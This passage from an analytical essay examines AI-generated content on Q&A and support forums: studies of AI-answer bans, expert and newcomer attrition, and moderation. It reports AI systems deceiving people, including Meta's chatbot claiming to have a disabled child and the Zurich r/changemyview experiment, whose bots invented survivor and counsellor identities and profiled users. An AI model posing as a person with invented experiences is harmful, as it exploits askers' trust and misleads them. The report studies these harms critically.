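The removal of machine-written answers is unlikely to explain any change in how much people asked on its own, because there were so few to remove. Ma and colleagues ran a detector over 230,000 answers and labelled 3.6 percent as machine-written. The rate was about the same in both groups of communities before the bans, then fell sharply in those with a ban and rose slightly in the others.

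The woman who feels sick every morning would post as long as she expected machines to write fewer than one in six replies, so cutting the share from 3.6 percent to zero wouldn't change her decision. Removing so few answers could change the minds only of people who were already nearly undecided, and it is hard to see how there could be enough of them to raise the number of questions by a quarter.

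The detector could have missed many machine-written answers, because it was an early one, built to recognise ChatGPT and its predecessors, and it flagged an answer only when it put the probability of machine authorship above 90 percent. But even if it caught only half of the machine-written answers and never flagged a human-written one by mistake, the true share would be about 7 percent, well below one in six.

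The drop in quick solutions suggests that the detector missed some of ChatGPT's influence. In non-technical communities, a question got about 1.3 answers on average. If 3.6 percent of those were machine-written, there were about 5 machine-written answers per 100 questions. Even if askers had quickly accepted all of them, and no person had provided a quick solution in their place after the ban, the share of questions with a quick solution would have fallen by at most 5 points, but it fell by 6.7. Longer and harder questions may explain the rest of the drop, or members may have used ChatGPT for drafts that they reworded before posting, which a detector would often miss.

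The ban could have affected askers more by changing their beliefs than by removing answers. Someone in her position who thought that machines wrote 30 percent of replies, and who lowered that estimate to 5 percent after reading about the ban, would now post. This fits another result of Ma and colleagues, who found clear effects only in communities where people were already aware of AI text before the ban. A ban could not reassure people who had never worried about AI text. But awareness was probably highest where machine-written answers were most common, so better answers after the removals could also explain the result.

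After a ban, a larger share of the questions came from experienced members, who are the most likely to read a site's announcements. A newcomer who arrives from a search engine has probably never heard of the ban. So the extra questions seem to have come largely from existing members, and the study gives little reason to think that bans brought back outsiders who had stayed away because they doubted the answers.

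Experienced members may have had other reasons to post more. Moderators who announce a ban are paying attention to their site, and an argument about AI brings people to it. Anything else the moderators did at the same time would also be counted as an effect of the ban. Matching communities by age, size and subject can't remove these influences. Nobody has tried the experiment that would separate the effect of announcing a ban from the effect of deleting answers, in which some communities would delete machine-written answers without announcing it and others would announce a ban without enforcing it.

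It matters which explanation is right because chatbots have improved so much. The study covers the ChatGPT of early 2023, and people asked more only on subjects where it was unreliable. If people had been avoiding bad answers, a ban should do less today, since current models are reliable on many more subjects. It might also prevent more quick solutions, as it did on subjects where ChatGPT was already good. Ma and colleagues expect the gap between technical and non-technical subjects to narrow as models improve. If askers wanted a person, a better model shouldn't weaken the effect and might strengthen it, because anyone content with a machine's answer will already have gone to a chatbot.

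### Studies that found fewer questions

Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, studied the same wave of bans and estimated that they reduced the number and quality of both questions and answers, and that members resolved fewer questions. The estimates come from a generalised synthetic control, which uses forums without a ban to estimate how each banning forum would have developed without one.

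One proposed explanation for the fall has two steps. When moderators removed machine-written answers, people replaced only some of them, and the replacements were on average even worse than the ones removed. Askers then got fewer and poorer answers, so they had less reason to post, especially if they had a good question.

*Unraveling the Impact* (Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan, 2023) studied only Stack Overflow, comparing it with the subreddit r/AskProgramming. After the ban, Stack Overflow had fewer questions, fewer answers and fewer first-time contributors. Its members wrote longer answers in more complex and more positive language, and those answers received more upvotes. The wording of questions didn't change.

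They then ran an experiment in which 440 people imagined such a situation. When a site restricted AI text, contributors made more effort to show what they knew. Contributors have a reason to do this when a site is trying to detect chatbots, which may also explain the longer answers in Ma's non-technical communities, so longer answers don't prove that the advice improved. Voters on Stack Overflow did seem to prefer them, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and Zheng's finding that quality fell.

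The studies disagree about how bans affected the number of questions partly because they cover different sites. Ma and colleagues left out Stack Overflow, which they say dominates Wang and Zheng's data. They found no clear change in technical communities, but their margin of error there runs from a fall of 9 percent to a rise of 24 percent, so their results are consistent with a moderate fall.

Timing is a more serious problem for any study of Stack Overflow. The ban came within days of ChatGPT's release, so a drop in questions that began that week could be due to either. Ibrahim and Zaki raised this objection to del Rio-Chanona's estimate. Borwankar's comparison with Reddit has a similar problem, because it could mistake ChatGPT's effect for the ban's. Programming forums on Reddit held up well after the release, so Stack Overflow would have lost ground to r/AskProgramming even without a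 ban.

Borwankar and colleagues checked their results against Italy's temporary nationwide ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which began months after Stack Overflow banned machine-written answers. The Italian ban helps to show how people write answers without a chatbot. It is less useful for explaining why people ask questions, because Italians had lost ChatGPT as an alternative to the forum, whereas programmers can still use it when their forum bans machine-written answers.

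The two accounts of asking can also both be right, for different kinds of questions. A programmer who can test an answer gains little from a ban, and if it leaves her with fewer answers, the site is less useful to her. Someone who asks how to address a letter to a bereaved colleague can't test the reply and may care who wrote it. In Ma's non-technical communities, answers per question held steady as questions increased, so the shortage that Wang and Zheng describe did not occur. Still, both studies found that bans led to fewer questions being solved, or to later solutions, which hurt the people who asked them.

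### Rules since 2023

Researchers don't seem to have repeated these comparisons for any later rule change, and doing so on Stack Exchange would now be difficult. Seven weeks after Ma's data end, the company weakened the bans with the policy that preceded the moderators' strike. According to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a notice on Server Fault, moderators could no longer act on a post even if a detector identified it as AI-generated. In February 2024, Stack Exchange began requiring members of every site to credit AI text by default and let individual sites choose a full ban, which left no sites without a rule for comparison.

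The company ran one test of its own on Stack Overflow, in which some members saw a banner reminding them of the ban when they were about to write an answer. They answered about as often as other members, and people flagged fewer posts as AI-generated. So a reminder can discourage machine-written answers without reducing the overall number of answers. But the ban applied to everyone in the test, and the company reported nothing about askers.

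Since then some communities have loosened their rules and others have tightened them. By late 2025 Server Fault, which had started with deletions and suspensions, let members quote AI text if they credited it and used it to support their own words. MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, has a narrower policy. According to its help page, *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will probably delete a post if they judge that an AI produced the mathematics in it. Julia Discourse, the forum for the programming language Julia, has relabeled its spam flag "Spam or Generative AI", according to its *Updates to the site guidelines, especially regarding gen-AI*, but it still allows members to use AI for translation and light editing.

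Other sites explicitly promise answers from people. PokéBase, where Pokémon players ask about the games, repeated its 2023 ban for newer members and told them that answers should be based on manual research or a real person's experience. On the community site MetaFilter, members argued for a stricter rule in its question section in the February 2025 thread *the case for banning chatgp* (2025). One wrote that she asked there because "I want people's relevant personal experiences", and had already chosen not to use ChatGPT. Another suggested advertising the site as free of language models to attract new users. These comments were among the most popular in the thread, but their readers were existing members of a site known for conversation, and nobody measured whether they went on to ask more.

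One member of the thread objected that a ban would discourage people with poor English or reading disorders from using AI to improve their posts. None of the studies of bans measured this. If some people stopped asking because they could no longer use AI to polish their questions, and a larger number started because they expected a human reply, the total would still rise and the loss would not show.

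Stack Overflow has kept its ban on members posting machine-written answers while building AI answers of its own. In February 2025 it began testing, on volunteering Stack Exchange sites, a tool that drafted answers and kept them hidden until members had checked and edited them (Stack Overflow, *Answer Assistant*, 2025). DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* noted that the ban was still in place. In December 2025 the company launched AI Assist, which answers users directly and draws on old posts from the network when it can (Stack Overflow, 2025).

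By then the ban had been in force for three years, and the site had lost nearly all its new questions. The ban may have slowed or hastened that fall, but it didn't keep programmers asking questions. This is consistent with Wang and Zheng's account, and with the lack of any clear gain in the technical communities that Ma and colleagues studied. Ma and colleagues found gains in small communities on non-technical subjects, but those gains cover four months when many people had not yet tried a chatbot.

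## What askers lose when a responder pretends to be a person

A ban on machine-written answers removes correct answers along with wrong ones, and plain lists of facts along with made-up life stories, though these affect the asker differently. Suppose a runner asks about a torn knee ligament. One reply tells her to keep running on it, which is bad advice whoever wrote it. Another is an undisclosed machine answer, a set of sound exercises that a member copied from a chatbot without saying so. A third invents a personal experience. It begins "I tore mine in 2019", although its author is a bot or a member who has never hurt a knee.

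People who argue about AI on forums often fail to separate bad advice from deception about who wrote it. Critics cite errors as a reason to condemn every pasted answer, while defenders cite good advice as if it showed that nobody had misled the asker.

### Deceiving by silence and by statement

Deceiving someone means leading them to believe something false when you know or could easily find out that it is false, and they haven't agreed to be misled, as poker players and readers of novels have.

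People can deceive by keeping quiet, but only if others have good reason to read something into the silence. Readers of Stack Overflow have such a reason because the site bans machine-written answers. A member who pastes one without saying so leads them to believe that he wrote it. In a group where everyone pastes from chatbots and knows that the others do, the same silence misleads nobody.

An invented personal history misleads the asker whatever the site's rules on machine-written answers. Suppose a runner asks about a knee injury and gets a machine-written answer that includes the sentence "I tore mine in 2019." If she believes it, she believes in an injury that never happened. She can ask a physiotherapist to check the exercises in the answer, but she can't check whether the injury was real.

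The definition also has to cover people who paste chatbot text under their own names. Suppose a forum member who has never opened a radiator pastes in four true sentences about sludge. If the forum forbids pasting chatbot text, he deceives readers about who wrote the answer, and perhaps about how much he knows. If the text also includes "in my experience, a flush fixes this nine times out of ten", that sentence is a false claim about his own experience. He lied if he read it and left it in, and was careless if he never read it, but either way the asker relies on repairs that never happened.

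The heating engineer in Warsaw can honestly post that sentence if nine in ten of his own flushes have worked, even though a chatbot wrote it. How much of an answer a machine wrote doesn't affect whether the experience it describes is real.

Members can easily post an invented life story by accident. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, explains in a Discover article that a language model continues a text in the way its training data make likely, which in a support group means a personal story with some sympathy.

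### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, a subreddit with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They award a mark called a delta to comments that shift their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates.

Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software chose posts that a model could answer with knowledge from before 2024 and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models that wrote the replies used these guesses. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came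 from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software produced 16 candidate replies, a model picked one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions to the profiling model included the claim that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", but nobody had asked them.

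The researchers started with 34 accounts. Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*), and the other 13 kept posting. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments, which won 137 deltas.

Many of the comments relied on invented life stories. In a thread about sexual violence against men, one account posted the story of a man who had survived statutory rape at 15. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes it at length. The CMV Mod Team's (2025) announcement in *META* lists other personas, including a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder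 reports another, a former surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, had a language model label the 1,532 comments that became public. In 42.9 percent of them, the supposed author claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history as a survivor, and 64.7 percent appealed to first-hand experience. Only 3.9 percent cited formal credentials. They checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. Earlier studies of the forum, which covered different threads, found that most counter-arguments by people made no claim to authority.

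According to the draft, 18 percent of comments in the personalised condition won a delta, compared with 17 percent in the generic condition and 9 percent in the community-aligned one. The figure for people replying directly to a post was 3 percent. Profiling therefore added almost nothing, and even the one-point difference could easily be chance. The margins of error run from 13 to 25 percent for personalised comments and from 12 to 23 percent for generic ones.

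The rates may also be too high. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that weren't later deleted. The Decoder's totals give a rate of 7.7 percent (137 ÷ 1,783), less than half the rate in the two best conditions. The totals may include comments that the draft left out, but people who found the replies unconvincing may also have been more likely to delete their posts. The draft doesn't compare comments that contained an invented life with comments that didn't, so it can't show whether the false biographies made the comments more persuasive.

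We also can't learn much from the rates about people seeking advice. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post, so members expect opposition and look for good points from any source. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband may act on the reply, and the experiment didn't measure whether people did that. Still, some threads were about subjects such as sexual violence, where a survivor's story is testimony, so its value depends on someone having lived it.

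### How the university and Reddit responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, waited for the university's reply, and told members about the experiment on 26 April. They said the researchers had switched from the arguments their ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

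In April 2024, the commission had already called the study "exceptionally challenging" and given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal, the insights were important, and it had no power to stop publication.

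Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a ...". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided within days not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also apologised to members and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

The team defended the study by arguing that people behave differently when they know somebody is trying to persuade them, so a study with consent can't show what a propagandist could achieve. In an interview with Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, accepts that research can go ahead without consent if the risk is low, no other method would answer the question, the knowledge is worth the intrusion, and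 researchers tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers need a school's permission to study its pupils. She thinks the study probably wasn't low-risk, because an AI posed as a trauma therapist.

The moderators disagreed that there was no other method. OpenAI had recently used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on the forum's members.

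### Koko and Meta

Koko, a non-profit service, passes messages between people in distress and volunteers who aren't therapists. In October 2022 it let volunteers edit, send or reject replies drafted by GPT-3. Its co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter in January 2023 that the test had covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. He reported that recipients had rated the AI-drafted replies higher than the ones volunteers wrote alone, and that replies had arrived in half the time. But the replies stopped working, he wrote, "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine".

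Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people and told them afterwards. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said they had misunderstood. He said the "people" in the tweet were himself and his team, and that every such reply carried a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If that is right, the replies were disclosed as AI-assisted, and a volunteer had approved each one.

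Users may not have understood the note. Ars Technica's report, reproduced on downes.ca, quotes the introduction to Koko's Discord server, which promised "real people who truly get you". Users there already described their problems to an automated Koko bot, which passed them on. Someone in distress could have thought the note meant that this bot had delivered the message.

Meta's chatbot claimed to be a parent even though its account was labelled as AI. In April 2024 a parent asked a private Facebook group for New York families whether anyone had experience of the city's gifted programmes with a child who was both gifted and disabled. 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* reported that the top-ranked comment came from an account named Meta AI. It began "I have a child who is also 2e", a term for such children, and praised the staff of a particular school.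 When members objected, the chatbot posted an apology, quoted in Newsday: "I'm just a large language model, I don't have experiences or children."

The parent may not have asked for a machine's opinion. According to a Meta help page that Fiesler cites, the assistant answered a group's question if somebody tagged it or if nobody replied within an hour. In a Boston-area group for giving away unwanted things, it offered a "gently used" camera that didn't exist.

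Probably nobody at Meta meant to mislead these people, and readers could see the account's name. But the company put software that writes such sentences into groups where people ask for experience, and it could easily have foreseen the result. Even a parent who knew from that label that a machine had written the comment couldn't tell whether its praise for the school summarised what real families had said or was made up.

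### An asker who was well advised

Suppose a woman posts in a forum for the partners of heavy drinkers. She describes the night her husband drove home drunk with their son in the car, which she has told nobody else about. A commenter answers, "I was married to a drinker for eleven years", and suggests opening her own bank account and joining a support group for families. She writes back with more, about her husband's job and her own drinking. She follows the advice, and it helps. Then she learns that a bot wrote the replies. If the only value of an answer were its effect on the person who asked, she would have nothing to complain about.

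An asker who confides in a commenter because she believes he has been through the same thing has a complaint if he turns out to be a program, even if the advice was good. A patient who undresses for an impostor has a similar complaint, even if the diagnosis was right, because the patient agreed only to a doctor's examination. The asker's complaint is mainly about what she added after the commenter answered, since any stranger or program could already read her first post. Members of r/changemyview objected on similar grounds when a model combined up to a hundred of a member's old posts, written for other conversations, to guess who that member was.

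A woman seeking advice about her husband's drinking may trust a commenter who claims to have been married to a drinker for eleven years, when a machine wrote the comment and invented the marriage. If the advice is sound, the invention may do no harm at first, but the story can also give her false expectations. If the commenter mentioned that her own husband stopped drinking once she had opened her own bank account, the woman may spend months waiting for the same thing to happen. Even after she learns the truth, she has to work out which of her expectations came from the invented marriage.

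The discovery also changes how she reads the next reply. Suppose she had been 80 percent sure that machines wrote 2 percent of the forum's replies, and had allowed a 20 percent chance that they wrote 40 percent. (The numbers are invented.) On average she expected about 10 percent:

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6

The woman asking about the drug thinks machines write either 2 percent or 40 percent of replies, and gives the higher figure about a 20 percent chance. A reply is twenty times as likely to come from a machine if the higher figure is right. After finding one machine-written reply, she should be 83 percent sure of the higher figure and expect machines to write about 34 percent of replies. She stops posting when she expects 17 percent, so a single exposed bot could drive her away, even though people might have answered her next question honestly.

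The asker wouldn't have become distrustful if nobody had told her that the responder was a machine. This is a problem for Hurst's condition that researchers inform participants afterwards, because informing them spreads the distrust. But if the researchers say nothing, she goes on confiding in a machine she takes for a fellow sufferer. The people who ran the bot caused the distrust, even if someone else reveals what they did.

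### Objections

The Zurich researchers felt that their bot "did little harm", and the university agreed that the risks were minimal. Neither is known to have asked the people who received the comments. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that the experiment left him feeling violated, because he had come to the forum for "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes a post in which Fiesler took members' reactions to the announcement as evidence of harm. These reactions come from people who chose to speak, so they don't show how many recipients of the comments would have minded.

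A person can be wronged without being harmed, though. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off and may never know, but he has wronged you by using your house without your permission. In the same way, whoever ran the bot wronged the woman by using her trust without her permission.

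The objection is more convincing as a point about how serious the wrong is. One of the AI comments in Jaidka and Ahmed's data defends the quality of Costco's chicken, and their labelling found no claim in it about who the author was. Someone who lost that argument to a machine was wronged only slightly. The wrong is more serious the more a person confided and the more she relied on the responder's invented life.

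The forum's members had reason to expect a person, because the forum banned undisclosed AI text and Reddit bans misleading impersonation. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article asked why it should matter whether an AI wrote the words when everybody on the forum was pseudonymous. A pseudonym hides a name, but many people use one so that they can tell the truth about something embarrassing. Another reader described a small Reddit group for players of an old video game, whose members she knew well enough to be sure that they were human. Sensible askers treat a stranger's story as probably honest, though not as proof, and it is less likely to be honest if a bot can write any story on demand.

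Some people also make up affairs and illnesses for attention. An asker who learned that her adviser was a bored student with an invented past would have much the same complaint as one misled by a bot. This doesn't excuse using bots to deceive people, but a rule against machine text would miss some invented stories.

The main difference between a person and software that pretends to be one is how many false stories one operator can supply. A person has to write each story and may contradict an earlier one. The Zurich software wrote 16 replies to every post and kept the one that the judging model ranked highest, so it posted a false biography whenever one helped a reply win. The researchers described their 10 to 15 comments a day as negligible beside the forum's 7,000, about 0.2 percent of the total. But the comments appeared in 1,515 threads, and according to the draft paper, no user voiced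 a suspicion that an AI had written them, though Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

### Whether askers confide less afterwards

If this argument is right, people who learn that machines reply in their forum should post less, or leave out embarrassing details. None of these cases produced evidence on whether askers in health, grief or relationship forums do so. Nobody seems to have published a count of posts on r/changemyview before and after the announcement. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots there, but nobody has measured whether they do. Morris's tweet about Koko isn't good evidence that askers turn away once they learn the truth, because he later said it described his own team.

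Research on why people use these forums gives some reason to think askers lose something when a responder pretends to be a person. Fiesler describes studies of fathers, young LGBTQ+ people and people with chronic illnesses who valued online groups because the other members had similar experiences. She predicts that chatbots could undermine these benefits. Some of Rubin's participants also chose to wait for a human reader who wouldn't reply.

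Posting on Reddit's support forums kept pace with posting on hobby forums after ChatGPT's release. But Ibrahim and Zaki didn't measure whether members knew of machine-written replies, and a count of posts can't show whether people are holding back details.

Some people might confide more in a machine, since Shi's participants expected less judgment from one. Someone ashamed of her drinking might tell it what she wouldn't tell a neighbour, but only if she knows it is a machine.

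A better test would measure how much personal detail people included in their posts on support forums before and after moderators exposed a bot on a known date, then compare the change with that in similar forums. Researchers would have to follow individual accounts to find out whether the people who had confided in the bot ever posted again, which Ibrahim and Zaki avoided to protect members' privacy.

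## Who stays to answer, and how sincere askers come under suspicion

Machine-written posts can harm an asker even if she never receives one. The expert who would have answered her may have left the forum, and the people still there may mistake her question for a bot's and scroll past it.

### Experts who stop answering

For the working paper *When Effort Stops Signalling* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland Business School tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months to study who was leaving. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), less established members tended to leave first, but high-reputation members left at a rising rate after 2022, so the gap between the two groups kept narrowing.

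This doesn't mean that experts were the most likely to leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 6% of newer members left each month throughout, while the monthly rate for experts rose from 1% to 4%. Experts would still be less likely to leave than newer members, even though the site was losing them four times as fast as before. TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* went further than Ching's result when it reported that the best contributors were "leaving in droves".

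Ching calls his explanation *signal compression*. Once anybody can post an answer that looks expert, an expert's effort no longer stands out, and the people who spent longest acquiring their knowledge lose the most. This is the earlier argument about job applicants and degrees, seen from the applicant's side. It fits earlier economic research on why people answer. Lei Xu and two co-authors, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What makes geeks tick?* (2015), compared what members did before and after finding a new job, and concluded that career concerns were an important reason for contributing. If a high score stops impressing employers, members have less reason to earn one.

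The timing of the departures can't show that this is why experts left, because ChatGPT changed several things for them at once. They had fewer questions to answer. Research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent after ChatGPT's release. An expert who finds no questions in her field will gradually stop visiting, however much people admire her. She also has less reason to visit because she can take her own questions to a chatbot.

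Other experts may have left in protest. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) describes members' worries about credit, payment and autonomy in the company's AI projects. Moderators also went on strike in the same period, in 2023.

Comparing topics wouldn't settle the matter either, because both explanations predict that Python experts will leave before experts in something obscure. Chatbots do best on common subjects such as Python, where an expert's answer looks most like a machine's, and those subjects also lost questions fastest. It would be more useful to know what experts did just before they left. An expert who is running out of questions keeps answering the same share of those that suit her, whereas one who feels unappreciated starts to skip suitable questions.

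The nearest thing to such a test gives Ching's explanation mixed support. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* examined members who had mostly answered questions in the year before ChatGPT. They posted fewer answers after its release, with an immediate drop of about 0.2 per person from a level that had started at 3.8. But the share of their answers that askers accepted rose by about 2 percentage points, so askers were recognising these experts' work more often. Experts might still feel overlooked by other readers or by employers, and the data stop in November 2023.

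Earlier research on Stack Overflow mostly found that beginners were leaving. Burtch, Lee and Chen found that experienced contributors stayed active, according to the summary in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow*. *Engagement or Entanglement* also reports fewer questions and answers from members with less expertise on a leading question-and-answer site. But Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a decline at every level of experience, according to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*. These results are compatible if beginners left at once and experts followed over the next year or so, which is roughly the pattern Ching describes. Losing beginners needn't make the answers worse, but losing experts matters a good deal to someone with a hard question, because few other members can answer it.

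### Newcomers who don't come back

Experts retire from forums for all sorts of reasons, and a healthy site replaces them from among its newer members. Junlei Du and four colleagues at Beijing Normal University looked at whether this still happens in a preprint of August 2026, *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation*. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) gives a detailed account of it. They followed seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025 and measured the share of newcomers who were still active a year after arriving:

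| Sites | Before generative AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% |

Du and colleagues interpret these figures to mean that the more easily a subject's knowledge can be written as code or formulas, the more newcomers stay away. That is true in percentage points. In relative terms, though, the last two groups each lost about a quarter of the newcomers they would have kept, and only the two code-heavy sites lost nearly half.

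People still came to ask questions and fewer returned, but this evidence covers only two sites, one of which is about AI. ChatGPT's release may have brought that site curious people with a single question, who would have lowered the figure even if nothing had put them off. However, the share of askers who were posting for the first time fell by similar amounts in all three groups, which an influx of one-time visitors would not produce.

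The share of regular members who stayed, by contrast, fell only slightly. Among people with ten or more recorded interactions on the code-heavy sites, it was 57.7 percent before generative AI and 54.1 percent after, a difference that could be chance. This seems at odds with Ching's finding that departures accelerated, but Stack Overflow was not among the seven sites, and ten interactions is a low bar for an expert. Even if regulars leave no faster than before, their numbers shrink when nobody replaces them. On Data Science, the connected core of people who answered one another fell from 70 members in 2019 to four in 2024.

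The median wait for a first answer rose by two to five hours in all three groups, including Cooking and Travel. Having fewer questions competing for attention should have shortened the wait, so the loss of people willing to answer seems to have outweighed the loss of questions. The remaining questions may also be harder, and Du and colleagues report only an association between longer waits and shrinking networks.

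Strahringer (2026), in *Help Converts Newcomers, Not Veterans*, found that receiving help on Stack Overflow leads newcomers to help others but has no such effect on long-standing members. Newcomers who take their first questions to a chatbot instead have no help from the forum to repay, so it may lose some who would later have answered questions themselves.

### What AI does for the people who answer

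AI could make up for some of these losses by helping the remaining members answer more. Shan and Qiu (2025) studied this on Stack Overflow in *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users’ Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*. Alsup (2025) reports in *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities* that members who used AI tools posted almost 17 percent more answers a day than those who didn't, and that their answers were about 23 percent shorter and easier to read. Members who relied heavily on the tools took part less, which Shan and Qiu attribute to the mental effort of reading and correcting their output.

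They recommend moderate, responsible use over an outright ban, and 17 percent more answers is a real gain for an asker whose question would otherwise go unanswered. But the count includes wrong answers. The journal received their paper in May 2023, so it began as a study of the earliest chatbots, which often got programming questions wrong. Checking a draft from a current model should take less effort, and the point at which reliance becomes a burden has probably moved.

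AI also lets people answer questions when they never did before. *Navigating the Changing Landscape* offers this as a reason why members who had mostly asked questions began to post more answers each. Some may always have wanted to give something back but lacked the knowledge or confidence. The researchers found few new answerers, though. Of these habitual askers, 7,308 had answered at least one question in the year before ChatGPT. In the year after, 4,506 of them answered none, and only 611 people who had not been answering began to. The number of answers per person rose largely because occasional answerers dropped out of the average.

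Some of that loss is ordinary turnover, since the researchers chose people who were busy in the first year, and busy people tend to slow down. Even so, AI does not seem to have brought in nearly enough helpers to replace those who stopped.

### Moderators judging by eye

Where rules forbid machine-written posts, moderators have to decide which posts break them. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 volunteers who did this on Reddit. Between them they moderated more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million subscribers. The researchers held the interviews in the summer of 2023 and recruited only from communities that restricted AI content, so the findings are early and come from people who were already worried about it.

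Nine of the 15 moderators complained about quality. The moderators of r/AskHistorians, a forum known for long, sourced answers, were getting posts that looked well researched but had invented citations. Ten worried about the social life of their communities. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, wanted members to write in their own words even when a chatbot would have been right. Eight expected AI to make spam and manipulation harder to police.

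An r/AskHistorians moderator pointed out that people can post machine text "so fast", while moderators have to read it in full to assess it. Twelve of the 15 moderators judged posts by wording and form, six by whether a post matched the account's earlier ones, and four by whether it followed the community's usual style. Six pasted suspect posts into detectors, which moderators generally considered unreliable. They were also careful about accusing people. One said the team might have to watch an account for some time before banning it, to avoid banning somebody who had never used ChatGPT.

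Most of the moderators relied on their own judgment to spot AI posts, which concerned Lloyd and colleagues more than the workload did. In tests, readers mostly do little better than guessing, and they share the same mistaken rules of thumb. Moderators may well do better, because they know their communities far better than a volunteer in an experiment does and can look at an account's history, but nobody checked their verdicts. Seven said that AI posts had become rarer after they introduced rules, which could mean that members complied or that the remaining posts had become harder to spot.

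The problem has since grown. In May 2025, Reddit's chief executive called unwanted AI content "the worry I hear most often" from users and moderators, a remark that Lloyd and colleagues quote. Boran (2026) reports in *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era* that in the spring of 2026 the moderators of r/programming temporarily banned posts about language models as well as posts written by them, complaining of repetitive posts and poorer discussion. While the ban lasted, a programmer with a real question about using a language model had to ask it elsewhere.

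### Machine-written questions

On Reddit, machine text is probably more common in questions than in answers. Ibrahim and Zaki found extra growth in the opening posts of advice forums but not in the comments, and Pangram's scan flagged 13 percent of long posts but very few replies. Short replies are harder for software to classify, so part of that difference may come from the limits of detection.

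Many of those posts probably came from sincere askers who explained their problem to a chatbot and let it write the question. Others are invented. A fake family quarrel that draws hundreds of sympathetic replies earns karma, and some subreddits require a minimum amount before an account can post. Moderators call this karma-farming. It predates ChatGPT, but a moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues that AI had made it harder to detect. The moderator also described an attempt to sway opinion using accounts built up with automated comments. In r/CryptoCurrency, promoters disguised advertisements for a coin as an ordinary member's research.

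Invented questions harm the people who answer them. Suppose a volunteer on a bereavement forum has an hour a week and spends 15 minutes on each reply, so she helps four people. If 13 percent of the posts she chose were invented, she would waste about one reply every two weeks, which is tolerable. It is likely to bother her more that she shared her own experience of widowhood to comfort a widow who didn't exist. Once she finds out, she may hold back with the next widow, who is real.

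A moderator of r/changemyview objected to machine-written opinions on similar grounds. Members there put effort into changing someone's mind, and when a chatbot wrote the opinion, there is no mind to change. "If I wanted to, I could go argue with ChatGPT," the moderator said. Another moderator thought such posts discouraged members who wanted to write their own.

Pangram found most machine text on Reddit in long posts. Forums have long urged people to give the full story, because readers can't help with a marital problem or a rash described in one line. A volunteer who skips long, orderly posts to avoid the invented ones will also miss the sincere askers who took the most trouble over their questions.

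### Real people taken for bots

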